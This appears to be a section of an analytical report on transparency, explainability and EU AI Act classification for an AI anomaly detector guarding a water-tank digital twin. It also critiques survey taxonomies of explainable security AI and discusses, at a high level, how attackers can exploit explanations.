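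Those problems need other safeguards. Cryptographic checks can detect that someone has altered the twin's parameters or a reading on its way from the sensor, but not that the sensor itself sent a false value or that an authorised engineer entered the wrong floor area. Finding these errors requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the twin or its data. For example, timing how fast the tank fills from a measured inflow would expose the missing partition.

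## Transparency: who is told what, and at what cost

If an attacker changed the tank's floor area in the twin to hide a forged level, an explanation of the prediction would reveal nothing wrong. A record of changes to the twin would show the new figure, when it was entered and which account entered it. The record doesn't explain alarms, but it makes the system more transparent to anyone who can read it.

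Transparency is the availability of information about a system to a given audience. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in its guidance on AI in industrial plants, similarly distinguishes transparency about how developers built the whole system and how it operates from explainability, which concerns the reasoning behind an individual decision.

A plant can have either transparency or explainability without the other. If it stored the two flows, the level and the prediction every second, it would collect 345,600 numbers a day. An operator could have access to all of them and still not know within 8 minutes what to do about the tank. The message "The level gauge disagrees with the flow meters, so check the second gauge" is a useful explanation that doesn't reveal the alarm limit or the layout of the control network.

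### Six audiences for one alarm

The table sets out what different people need to know about the tank alarm. The times are rough.

| Audience | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Within the 8 minutes | The predicted and reported levels, the time to a possible overflow, a quick check, and a response that is safe for now |
| Analyst | Within hours | Recent logins, commands and changes to the twin, and whether other equipment shows similar signs |
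| Engineer | Within days | The twin's equations and parameters, the alarm limit, and the history of false alarms |
| Auditor | At the next review | What the system recorded, what the operator saw and did, and who approved the settings |
| Regulator | Before the detector goes into use, and soon after a serious incident | Test results and known weaknesses, then the harm done and the owner's remedy |
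| Public | During any danger, and after the investigation | Whether the water is safe and will keep running, and later what happened |

The analyst must be able to tell a program's actions from a person's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that logs identify the AI separately from ordinary machines and users. If the program that throttles the inlet used the operator's account, the analyst could not tell from the log whether the operator, the program or an intruder had moved the valve.

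Engineers need more than an error rate. According to the same guidance, owners should know how many false positives to expect and how that number compares with the number of real events.

An auditor needs the explanation exactly as the operator saw it, so the system should save the text itself. According to the guidance, engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different answers. If the plant had stored only the readings, an auditor who reran the model might get sensible advice that the operator never received.

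A regulator judges how serious an event is by its consequences. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the EU definition of a serious incident, which covers an AI malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to serious harm to property or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A missed alarm that let the tank flood a building could qualify, but a false alarm that left customers without water for an hour probably would not, because the owner could restore the supply.

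The public needs prompt advice about any danger, but an early account of the cause may be wrong. At Oldsmar, the sheriff could have reported the changed chemical setting without announcing an intrusion that the FBI later could not confirm.

### What disclosure can give away

The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and safety documents among the data that attackers value and that stay useful for a long time. A detailed twin puts much of this information in one place, together with live readings. The Centre warns that centralizing operational data can help an attacker plan more targeted damage. It adds that a model trained on short-lived readings may retain information from them, so deleting the original data may not be enough.

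Explanations can also leak information. A counterfactual gives a reading at which the alarm would have stopped, so it almost inevitably reveals something about the alarm limit. An auditor needs the limit to judge whether the detector is strict enough, but an attacker could use it to work out how large a deviation would go unnoticed.

Some protections work just as well when everyone knows about them. The relief valve on the pipe opens at 12 bar whether or not the attacker has read the manual. An owner can sometimes make an alarm limit similarly safe to disclose. Suppose a controller closes the tank's inlet when the reported level reaches 2.9 m. If the twin's prediction is right, a forged reading can hide at most 0.20 m of water before the alarm goes off, so the true level stays below

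2.9 + 0.20 = 3.1 m,

and the rim is at 3.2 m. Knowing the limit would not help an attacker make the tank overflow in this way. If the controller waited until 3.1 m, the water could reach the rim without an alarm, and the owner would be relying on the attacker not knowing the limit. Closing the inlet earlier would be safer, because a former employee might remember the figure.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In the example of the partition that reduced the tank's floor area, the builders could have corrected the twin if somebody had shown them the area it was using. They wouldn't have needed the alarm limit or a network diagram.

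### Access by role

Owners can give each audience only the information it needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises them to control who can view, access or modify plant data. It also prefers designs that push data out of the control network without leaving a permanent route back in. In the tank example, the operator could see the readings and the advice, the analyst could search the logs, and the engineer could open the equations and the limit. The auditor could inspect everything, but only at the plant and without taking copies.

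The number of copies matters. Suppose that each copy held outside the plant has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. With five copies, the chance that at least one leaks is about 5%. With 20, it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Role-based access removes most of the conflict for the operator, who needs very little secret information to manage the alarm. It helps less with the auditor, who may need the most sensitive details to find a flaw. It also fails if an attacker takes over an engineer's account.

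Strict access rules can do harm in an emergency. If the second level gauge were visible only to engineers and permission took ten minutes, the tank would overflow before the operator could check the gauge. The owner should therefore decide in advance what the operator can see without asking. Other information can be released later. For instance, an owner could publish an old alarm limit after replacing it.

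### Whether the EU AI Act covers the detector

Under the EU's AI Act, most transparency duties for such a system apply only if it is classified as "high-risk". Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a safety component is one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them.

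Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that only looks for intruders on the plant's network is therefore outside point 2. The text on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists systems that monitor water pressure as possible safety components. A detector meant to prevent overflows could also be a safety component, even if it detects attacks too, because it is not intended solely for cybersecurity.

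The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow the category further. Under the draft, a safety component has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. The result for the tank depends on what the vendor intends the detector to do:

| Intended purpose | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Alert analysts to suspicious network traffic | Not high-risk |
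| Close the inlet to prevent an overflow | High-risk |
| Warn the operator, who decides whether to close the inlet | Unclear |

The water examples suggest that the detector that warns the operator is high-risk, because they include a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. The electricity examples are less consistent, and the tank alarm fits both one that is high-risk and one that is not. On the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, anomaly detection in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only enriches the operator's decision.

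The draft also states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so cannot by itself take the system out of the high-risk category. That makes it hard to see why an operator's check should matter so much in the electricity example.

Backup protection may also matter, because under the draft readers should consider whether an independent system could prevent the harm. If the owner fitted a mechanical float that closed the inlet before the water reached the rim, the detector might no longer count as a safety component. The tank would be safer, but the vendor might then have to tell the owner less about the detector.

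The draft would also limit point 2 to plants run by organisations that a member state has identified as critical entities under a separate EU directive, so a small waterworks without that status would not be covered. Vendors have to classify a product before selling it but may not know whether a customer is critical, because the owner of a critical plant would not have to reveal its status. The European Commission says vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and buyers can demand this in their contracts without saying why.

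The Act may not cover simple detectors, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A neural network that predicts the level would meet that definition, but a mass-balance check that engineers wrote by hand might not. This gap is less harmful than it might seem, because people can follow the handwritten check without much help from the vendor.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, before the July amendment changed the definition of a safety component. The part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The vendor of a detector in the unclear category can use the draft as evidence of the Commission's view, but a court could disagree.

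According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the duties for Annex III systems, which include critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I has until 2 August 2028. If the tank detector is high-risk under point 2, the December 2027 date applies.

### What the Act gives each audience

*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

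For the tank, good instructions would warn that a forged level reading and a faulty inflow meter can set off the same alarm. They would also state how quickly the prediction goes wrong if the floor area is out of date. But the Act only requires a description of how the system explains its output "where applicable", so a vendor could argue that clear instructions are enough and that individual alarms need no explanation.

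An owner that develops a detector for its own plant is both provider and deployer under the Act's definitions, so the instructions are for its own staff. They could still be useful, since the engineer who built the detector may have left by the time it raises a puzzling alarm.

If the owner buys the detector, the vendor may want to protect its own secrets. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces a provision of Article 25 that keeps trade secrets and confidential business information protected despite some duties to share information along the supply chain. An owner who wants more detail than the Act guarantees has to negotiate for it.

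The version of Article 14 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection company, requires the vendor to enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation.

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes may not change what people do. In Bono's trial, analysts who had been told that the AI made mistakes still missed many of the threats it had wrongly cleared. A warning in the tank detector's manual could satisfy part of Article 14 but have little effect on the operator's decisions. Showing the second gauge next to the alarm would probably help more.

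Article 86 gives some people affected by an AI-assisted decision a right to an explanation but, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III. A family left without water because the operator closed the inlet after a false alarm could not use this article to demand an explanation, even if the detector was high-risk.

For the systems it covers, Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. AlgoSoc points out that the article matters only where data protection law does not already give a right to an explanation. Data protection law is unlikely to help the family either, since an alarm about a tank is not normally a decision based on personal data.

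The exclusion is defensible because the operator is deciding about a tank, not a particular customer, and an explanation available to every household would also be available to an attacker. But the family could still be told that the alarm was false, how long the interruption lasted and what the owner has changed, since none of that would reveal how to attack the plant.

### Guidance that does not bind

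*Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (NIST IR 8356) addresses twins directly, but it is advisory and imposes no transparency duties on a plant's owner. NIST defines twins so broadly that the report's considerations are relevant to the tank's model even if the model cannot send anything back to the plant.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance is more specific about AI. The Centre published it in December 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and seven other agencies. The guidance covers AI for detecting anomalies in industrial plants, so an owner can apply it to an intrusion detector that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

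It advises owners to demand several things from vendors:

- details of the AI features in a product and where the vendor hosts the models
- a list of the product's software components
- notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor uses the plant's data
- control over when to switch AI features off

The notice about improper advice could matter most for the tank. If another customer found that the system diagnosed forged levels as sensor drift, the tank's owner would want to know before the next alarm. The vendor could describe the fault without naming the other plant.

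The guidance also tells operators to request clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions, and owners to explore interpretable models or explanation tools where possible, though it says whether these tools are adequate for industrial plants is an open question. It recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, which for the tank could mean looking inside.

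All of this is voluntary, as the document's disclaimer states. An owner can still make parts of it binding on a vendor by writing them into the purchase contract, which is best done while the vendor still wants the sale.

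## How taxonomies of explainable security AI describe the trade-offs

An owner writing a contract for a detector needs terms for what it should do, how its output should be explained and what the plant would give up in return. Surveys provide these terms in taxonomies, which sort detectors and explanations into classes. A taxonomy can make a trade-off easier or harder to notice, but it can't measure one. If two designs have the same labels but one leaves the operator far less time, a reader who compares only the labels will miss the difference.

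### The CyberAIT taxonomy

Sarker and colleagues searched databases such as Google Scholar and Scopus for combinations of terms like "cybersecurity", "explainable AI" and "digital twin". They considered peer-reviewed work published between 2010 and 2024 and judged each paper's relevance from its abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. They selected 142 papers, including 18 earlier surveys, but don't report how many the search returned or how many they rejected.

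To show what was missing from the 18 surveys, Sarker and colleagues graded them on ten aspects, such as threats to twins, explanation methods and CyberAIT itself. They gave the surveys the top grade in two of 180 entries, and gave their own paper the top grade on all ten aspects. They found no coverage of CyberAIT in 16 of the surveys and low coverage in the other two. Earlier surveys could hardly have covered a term that this paper introduced, but the grades suggest that few had treated the three aims together.

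Sarker and colleagues define automation as the use of automated processes, algorithms and tools for security tasks, which speeds up responses and frees staff for other work. Intelligence is the ability to learn, understand and apply knowledge, for example to detect anomalies or predict threats. Trustworthiness covers the reliability, integrity and credibility of the security mechanisms.

They sort AI methods into six families:

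- **Machine learning**, such as a decision tree that detects network intrusions.
- **Neural networks and deep learning**, such as a network that classifies faults in a twin of a power grid.
- **Rule mining and expert systems**, such as a rule that links certain user behaviour to a likely breach. The rules can come from experts, from data or from both.
- **Language models and multimodal intelligence**, such as a program that searches incident reports for signs of an attack, or one that combines network data with images from security cameras.
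- **Semantic knowledge**, such as a graph that links attackers, target organisations and types of malware.
- **Uncertainty modelling**, such as a Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities from incomplete or noisy data.

The families overlap. Deep learning is part of machine learning, as the paper itself states, and fuzzy methods appear under both rules and uncertainty.

The taxonomy then sorts explanations in five ways.

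| Way of sorting | Classes | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Model transparency | White-box, black-box | White-box: an intrusion-detection tree in which each path from root to leaf is a readable rule |
| Model specificity | For one type of model, for any model | For any model: LIME applied to fraud detection |
| Form of information | Visual, textual, numerical | Textual: a description of what a malicious Android app does |
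| Scope | Global, cohort, local | Local: the features that made a detector flag one network packet |
| Stage of modelling | Before, in or after the model | Before: a check of the training data for bias |

"Cohort" here means comparing a model with similar models trained on other data or with other settings. For the invented tank, an engineer could train one detector on summer data and another on winter data, then look at the alarms that only one raised.

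### Placing three detectors

Three detectors can be used to test the scheme. HySecTwin, the digital twin of a lighting system, applies crisp and fuzzy rules to statements based on an ontology. *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI* (2025), a review of 135 studies, describes an autoencoder for industrial control systems. This neural network flags readings it can't reproduce, and a version of SHAP provides the explanations. The twin in *Detect First, Explain Later* checks for violations of written constraints and uses a language model to describe any it finds.

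| | Rules on an ontology | Autoencoder with SHAP | Constraints with generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI family | Semantic knowledge, rules and, for the fuzzy rules, uncertainty | Deep learning, and so also machine learning | Rules for the alarm, language model for the text |
| Transparency | White-box | Black-box | White-box alarm, black-box text |
| Specificity | For this type of model | Depends on the version of SHAP | Constraint: for this type of model; text: adaptable to others |
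| Form | Textual | Numerical, often drawn as a chart | Numerical and textual |
| Scope | Local for one alarm, global for the whole set of rules | Local, or global when averaged | Local for one alarm, global for the list of constraints |
| Stage | In the model | After the model | In the model for the constraint, after it for the text |

Each detector should have one explanation label for each of the five ways of sorting, but a detector can fall into two classes within a single way of sorting. Sarker and colleagues list SHAP among the methods that work with any model, which is true of its general version. But Gradient SHAP, the version used with the autoencoder, also needs the network's gradients, so it works only with models that have them.

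The constraint twin has double labels because it gives the operator two explanations, the violated constraint and the text. Labelling each explanation separately would solve this and help the owner distinguish the constraint, which triggered the alarm, from the text, which could misstate the reason for it.

Sarker and colleagues don't apply all five ways of sorting explanations to the systems they review. Their summary table lists 17 systems, of which 13 have an explanation label, and most of those are sorted in only one way. For example, a Twitter bot detector that uses LIME has only the label "visual", although by the paper's own definitions its explanations are also local and suitable for any model.

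A model can be correctly labelled white-box and still be hard to understand. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) found studies that had made a readable model incomprehensible, for example by replacing input names with integers. A rule that raised the tank alarm when "input 17 minus input 4 exceeds 0.2" would still count as white-box, but an operator with only 8 minutes could do little with it.

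#### What the labels leave out

The classes don't show whether an explanation is correct. When an attacker forged the tank's level reading, SHAP pointed to the inflow meter with one baseline and to the level sensor with another. Both explanations would get the same labels under all five ways of sorting.

The labels don't show how long an explanation takes to use either. "Check the second gauge" and a page that takes 3 minutes to read are both local, textual explanations. Tools also take time to learn. Nadeem and colleagues cite a fairly simple one that plots an autoencoder's errors and lists the largest anomalies, and say analysts can need a full day to get used to it.

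The labels also don't show who decides what to do. Every label in the table would stay the same if the owner let the constraint twin close the inlet by itself instead of alerting the operator. In one example from Sarker and colleagues, a twin isolates compromised devices automatically, and in another, a system restricts a user's access until somebody has investigated. Although automation is one of their three aims, they don't sort systems by it.

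### Whether the three aims trade off

After defining the three aims, Sarker and colleagues write that a trade-off among them "is important" and illustrate the aims in a diagram. They don't say which aims conflict or how much of one an owner has to give up for another. They may be offering designers the sensible advice to balance all three, rather than reporting a finding.

The paper lists results from four studies on different tasks and data, which is not enough to establish a trade-off. To do that, researchers would have to compare the best available designs on all three aims.

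| Task | Detector | Paper's explanation label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | Two classifiers explained with SHAP | Global, local | 80.6% and 80.3% |
| Malware on a circuit board | Decision tree | White-box | 88.9% |
| Malware on a circuit board | Recurrent neural network | White-box | 97.7% |
| Malware on networked devices | Convolutional neural network | None | 97.5% |
| Phishing websites | Network combining text and images | Visual | 97% |

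Comparing detectors built for different tasks doesn't show how explanations affect accuracy, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The better of the explained intrusion detectors is 17 percentage points less accurate than the unexplained malware detector, while the explained phishing detector is almost as accurate as the malware detector. SHAP doesn't change the predictions of the model it explains, so adding it can't have made the intrusion detectors less accurate.

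Only the decision tree and the recurrent network come from the same study, by Pan and colleagues. The network was 8.8 percentage points more accurate. Sarker and colleagues report 0.9% false positives and 1.4% false negatives for the network, compared with 5.2% and 5.9% for the tree. Each detector's accuracy and two error figures add up to 100%, so the errors are apparently shares of all cases rather than the usual false-positive and false-negative rates. These results are some evidence that the more readable detector performed worse on this task, although the network could also use the order of events. They can't show a trade-off among all three aims because they don't measure automation or trust.

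The paper labels this entire study white-box, although it treats neural networks as black boxes elsewhere. A reader relying on this label could take the 97.7% as the accuracy of a readable model and conclude that there was no trade-off.

Sarker and colleagues also mention narrower trade-offs that would be easier to test. They want a balance between rule complexity and readability, and they warn that programs which extract rules from data can produce many redundant ones. Researchers could extract sets of 10, 50 and 500 rules from a plant's data, test each set against the same attacks, and time how long operators take to trace the alarms. They could also check whether deleting the redundant rules makes a set more readable without lowering event recall.

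#### Two meanings of trustworthiness

The paper defines trustworthiness as reliability, integrity and credibility, but on the same page explains it as "human-interpretable cyber decisions". Whether trustworthiness conflicts with intelligence depends on which meaning is used. Under the first, a detector that makes fewer mistakes is usually more trustworthy, so intelligence and trustworthiness mostly increase together. Under the second, they could conflict if the best detectors were too complex for people to understand.

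A detector can also be reliable or explainable without being both. A neural network might detect attacks reliably for years even though nobody could follow its calculations. A simple mass balance is easy to follow, but it would be unreliable if it used the wrong floor area. If a contract required only explainability, a vendor could try to meet it by attaching SHAP charts to a poor detector.

Sarker and colleagues observe that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "trustworthy" and "reliability" interchangeably, and they deliberately treat all of them as part of explainable AI. This helps a survey find relevant papers, but it makes the trade-off harder to measure. Rjoub and colleagues define trustworthiness as the degree to which a person, organisation or system is *perceived* as honest, reliable and ethical. This definition is closer to trust, which a persuasive explanation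 can raise without improving the system.

The meaning of automation also shifts. The paper first defines it broadly, then describes it as "reducing manual efforts with self-learning". The program that throttles the tank's inlet does work the operator would otherwise do, but it doesn't learn, so it counts as automation only in the broad sense.

#### A vocabulary and an agenda

The best defence of the paper is that a survey can be useful without measuring anything, by giving researchers a shared vocabulary and identifying work for them to do. Sarker and colleagues present theirs as a reference guide and call for empirical comparisons with current techniques, simulated attacks and real-world tests. Naming automation, intelligence and trust as aims is useful because an engineer who has measured only accuracy may ask how much work the detector saves and whether anyone should rely on it.

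The agenda is less helpful on the trade-off itself. Its ten research directions range from learning that protects private data to defences against adversarial attacks, but none involves measuring how much of one aim a design loses by gaining more of another. One direction is a proposed framework that would support automation, intelligence and trustworthy decisions together. Such a framework may well be possible, since a new design can improve on existing ones in every respect, and that is a reason to find out where the aims actually conflict before telling owners that they do.

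### Sorting by user and purpose

Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and used 75 of them to build a taxonomy of four purposes for explanations, grouped by who uses them. Model users, such as analysts and operators, want help with a decision. Model designers want to find flaws in the detector (verifying the model) or in the explanation method (verifying the explanations). Adversaries want to attack more effectively.

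This shows a difference that CyberAIT's five ways of sorting would not show. Two of the reviewed systems use a neural network's internal activations to highlight lines of code that the network flags as vulnerable. One is meant to show users why the network flagged the code, and the other lets designers check that the network relied on the right lines. The technique and the form of the explanation are much the same, but a good result for designers wouldn't show that the highlighting helps users.

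It also shows how little researchers know about users. Of the reviewed studies, 58% aimed to assist users, but only 14% included a user study, and these had a median of eight participants. In 17 cases the researchers didn't specify who the explanation was for, and in another six they treated users and designers as the same person. Nadeem and colleagues point out that analysts' time is expensive, which is why many researchers evaluate aspects that don't require people, such as faithfulness and computing time.

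The clearest trade-off here is between the needs of different audiences. Detail that helps an engineer find a flaw can slow down an operator, and information that helps either of them may also help an attacker. The taxonomy is less useful for comparing people within a class. For example, the tank operator, who has 8 minutes, and the analyst, who may have days, are both classed as model users.

Verifying explanations is the purpose that comes closest to covering correctness. In one test, researchers reset a neural network's weights to random values, erasing everything it had learned, and found that some explanation methods still picked up patterns in the input. In another, they planted a known trigger in images and checked whether the explanations pointed to it. These tests measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model, not whether the diagnosis is correct.

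Automation has no class of its own in this taxonomy, because assisting users presupposes that a person makes the decision. Nadeem and colleagues mention that some analysts have a contractual duty to review every alert. A program could then rank the alerts but not dismiss any, and neither a better detector nor a better explanation would remove that limit, because it would come from the contract.

### Sorting by security threat

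Rjoub and colleagues organise the literature by the threats and security problems that the systems address. This makes it easier to compare systems that address the same problem, such as phishing detectors, and less tempting to compare their accuracy with that of intrusion detectors. It also helps an owner who wants to know what others have tried against a particular threat.

The same threat can call for different trade-offs in different plants, because only some operators have time to check before it causes harm. An owner would have to include in the description of the threat how quickly it would cause harm in their plant.

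Rjoub and colleagues also excluded studies that aimed only to make models more transparent and didn't focus on explanation. This could leave out some detectors that need no separate explanation because their own steps are readable. Without those detectors, readers would find it harder to tell from the survey whether an owner could avoid post-hoc explanations altogether.

According to the taxonomies, models that explain their decisions can help automation by reducing false alarms and the need for human oversight, which saves money. But adding an explanation to a finished detector doesn't by itself prevent any false alarms. Reducing oversight because explanations exist is also risky, since an explanation can expose a mistake only if somebody reads it.

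*The survey on the dual nature of xAI challenges in intrusion detection* (2025) discusses 25 challenges and presents each as a research opportunity. Such a list can help a researcher choose a project, even if one detector faces several of the challenges, but it doesn't help an owner describe how two detectors differ.

### Including attacks on explanations

*Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI* covers both the usual classes of explanation and attacks on the systems that use them. Its selection of papers is easier to check than that of Sarker and colleagues. The search found 3,017 records, 1,412 after removing duplicates, and the reviewers read 195 in full and kept 135. Only 23 of those explicitly addressed industrial environments and used industrial data. Most of the others used general network benchmarks, so their results may not carry over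 to a water plant.

The review sorts detectors into those that people can interpret directly ("ante hoc") and those that need a post-hoc explanation. It states that limits on a model's size and form create an "inevitable trade-off" between performance and transparency. The argument shows less than that. If R is the set of readable detectors and D is the set of all detectors, then

best performance in R ≤ best performance in D,

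because every readable detector also belongs to D. The two sides can be equal, and then readability costs nothing. Whether they are equal depends on the plant and its data. The same passage acknowledges that readable models have performed competitively on many problems.

The boundary between the two classes is also uncertain. Like Almufarreh and colleagues, the review places random forests in both. It lists them among the directly interpretable models, but it also lists ensembles, which include random forests, among those that need post-hoc explanations. The same random forest could therefore be placed on either side of the supposed trade-off without any change to the model.

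Including attackers reveals a drawback that CyberAIT describes only in general terms. The review reports that attacks guided by SHAP evaded detection in 85–94% of attempts. In one study, they cut detection rates from 99% to between 34% and 50%. However, an attack that the review lists as not using explanations succeeded 94.3% of the time. Since the detectors and data differed, the success rates can't show how much the explanations contributed, so they aren't a strong argument for keeping explanations secret.

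Nadeem and colleagues describe a comparison within one study, which is better evidence. One attack tampered with the training data of malware detectors, using SHAP to choose which features to alter. It was up to three times as successful as a simpler method that used no explanations. Explanation methods can therefore help attackers in some cases.

Still, showing explanations to an operator doesn't necessarily create the danger. In several of the attacks, including the one that cut detection rates so sharply, the attackers built a substitute for the detector and ran the explanation method on that, which they could have done even if the real system had never explained an alarm. Hiding explanations helps more against attacks that use the system's own output, such as its counterfactuals.

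Attackers can also target the explanation. Nadeem and colleagues report that small changes to the input can alter an explanation without changing the detector's verdict. In the tank example, the alarm would still go off, but the explanation might point to a healthy flow meter. Adding an explanation would then make the system easier to attack, even if the attacker never saw it.

The review concludes that defences against such attacks would often obscure the detector so much that it could not be explained. That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for operators, who need few secret details, but it is more plausible for engineers or auditors.

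Sorting explanations by how attackers could exploit them doesn't show who acts on an alarm. An owner could add a label showing whether a program or a person does the work at each of the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed. The label would then distinguish a constraint twin that only alerts the operator from one that closes the inlet.
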